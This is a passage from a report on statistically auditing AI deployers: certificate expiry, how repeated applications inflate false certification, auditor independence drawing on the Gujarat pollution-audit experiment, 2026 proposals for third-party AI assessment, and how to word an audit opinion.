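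deVadoss would give each certificate a fixed horizon, counted in the number of tasks, and end it early if a monitor raises an alarm. He compares it to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which remains valid only while the required maintenance continues. Monitoring can't replace the expiry date, however. In his simulation, the monitor caught the jump from 2% to 20% after an average of 55 tasks. When the rate rose only to 8%, it raised an alarm in 45% of runs, after an average of 490 tasks.

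A reasonable starting schedule would be to check high-stakes deployers every quarter, run a panel test at every model update, and sample the whole group every year, as is usual in multi-site certification. The auditor should then adjust the intervals to the rate of change it finds.

### Trying again until an audit passes

Each new audit gives a bad product another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a product fails in exactly 5% of cases, which is the limit, and the test allows 12 failures in 400 cases. It will pass a single test about 3.6% of the time. If its owner changes nothing and applies 24 times, it has a 58% chance of passing at least once.

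deVadoss simulated 5,000 sequences of 24 applications. Each time, the product had a 70% chance of being acceptable, with a 2% failure rate. Otherwise, in what he calls the boundary case, its failure rate was exactly 5%. He compared three ways of setting the error allowance, meaning the permitted chance of a false certification.

| Rule for the error allowance | Sequences with at least one false certification | Acceptable products certified |
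|---|---|---|
| Reset to 5% at every application | 23.1% | 93.8% |
| Halve it at every application | 1.0% | 21.1% |
| Spend it on tests and earn some back with each certificate | 33.8% | 92.1% |

The 23% is the small chance of error at each application, accumulated over 24 applications: 1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.036)²⁴ ≈ 0.23. Halving prevents this because the allowances can never add up to more than 5%, but the test soon becomes too strict for good products. By the tenth application, the product may fail at most four of 400 cases. A product with a 2% failure rate fails eight on average, so it would pass only about 10% of the time.

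The last rule in the table, alpha-investing, limits the share of certificates that are false, not the chance of ever issuing one. In the simulation, which used only synthetic data, about one certificate in 35 was false under this rule. Resetting the allowance did better, at about one in 60, but it offers no protection if most applicants are bad. The simulation did not test that situation, because 70% of its products were acceptable. When the unacceptable products failed in 8% of cases instead of 5%, hardly any passed under any rule, so the danger comes mainly from products close to the limit.

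The certifier should keep a register of every attempt, including those with other certifiers, and refuse a repeat unless the configuration has changed. Otherwise, a platform could hire three auditors and publish the one favourable report. A firm could also divide one product into ten to obtain ten allowances. deVadoss proposes a single allowance for the whole firm, which it can divide among its products, but this requires the regulator to know which firm owns each product.

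### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An applicant that chooses its own auditor may not need repeated attempts to pass. The pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat had several safeguards on paper. Auditors needed qualified staff and a new licence every two years, could serve a plant for no more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for false reports. Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment there with randomly assigned and centrally paid auditors. They found that, despite the safeguards, 29% of ordinary audits, in which plants chose their own auditors, falsely reported a pollution reading as below the legal limit.

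Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The low price suggests that some auditors did not take all the measurements. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, and engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of their readings without warning. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

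The 80% fall in false passes was a drop of 23 percentage points. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully for the plants assigned to them, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest firms. The experiment changed several things at once, but non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped on their own.

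In the running example, a 20% recheck would split the 400 inspections into about 333 first inspections and 67 repeats. If all 333 first inspections are clean, the upper confidence bound is 0.90%, compared with 0.75% for 400 clean first inspections. But if inspectors who wanted repeat business passed half of the dangerous deployments they saw, the real bound after 400 clean reports would be about 1.5%. The rechecks are therefore worthwhile if there is any serious doubt about the inspectors.

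### Independent assessment in 2026

The accord the White House released on 29 September 2026 calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who may do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her company would benefit from a rule that favours accredited assessors. Her criticism is still sound, and the Gujarat results support her concern about independence.

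Desai welcomes a joint service from the accountants' body AICPA and the start-up AIUC, which combines SOC 2 examinations with AIUC's certificate for AI agents and retests the agents every quarter. Both organizations have a commercial interest in demand for such work. She also warns that assurance too expensive for small developers would leave gaps across the market, a concern that applies even more to small deployers.

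The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, surveyed state laws, federal bills, executive actions and industry plans in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). In a companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, it distinguishes several models:

- independent audits of particular uses
- private verification organisations that certify models
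- a single testing body
- government approval before release
- outside assessors who work inside AI companies

The group thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's hiring law, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Audits of particular uses come closest to an audit of deployers, while an assessor inside a model company would see little of how a pharmacy had configured the model.

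The Royal Statistical Society wants regulators to have the power to make firms generate evidence about high-risk systems, because existing records often omit the behaviour that matters. An auditor could use such a power to make a platform run planted accounts or repeat a set of questions after a model update. The Society also recommends more statistical expertise within regulators.

### Wording the opinion

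Desai argues that a report should state its scope, its limits and what the assessor excluded. Two opinions on the same 300/100 audit show how much the wording matters. The first claims too much:

> We audited the deployers of Model X and inspected 400 of them in depth. We found a few problems, which the deployers are correcting. We certify that the 10,000 deployers use the model safely.

This opinion extends the result to 9,600 deployers that nobody inspected, and "a small number" hides a 6% failure rate in the flagged tier. It also gives no date, so a reader could rely on it after the next model update. A defensible version would be:

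> Between 1 and 30 September 2026, we inspected 400 of the 10,000 deployers on the provider's customer list of 1 September. We drew 300 at random from the 500 flagged as high-stakes and 100 at random from the other 9,500. We found 18 dangerous deployments, all in the flagged group, and estimate that this group contained 30 in total. Our upper limits, each at 95% confidence, are about 40 dangerous deployments in the flagged group and about 280 among the others, so we give no verdict on the 10,000 deployers as a whole. We did not examine customers of resellers, users of downloaded copies, or any change made after 30 September. This opinion expires on 31 December 2026, or earlier if the provider replaces the model version. The provider chose and paid us, and an independent team repeated 20% of our inspections.
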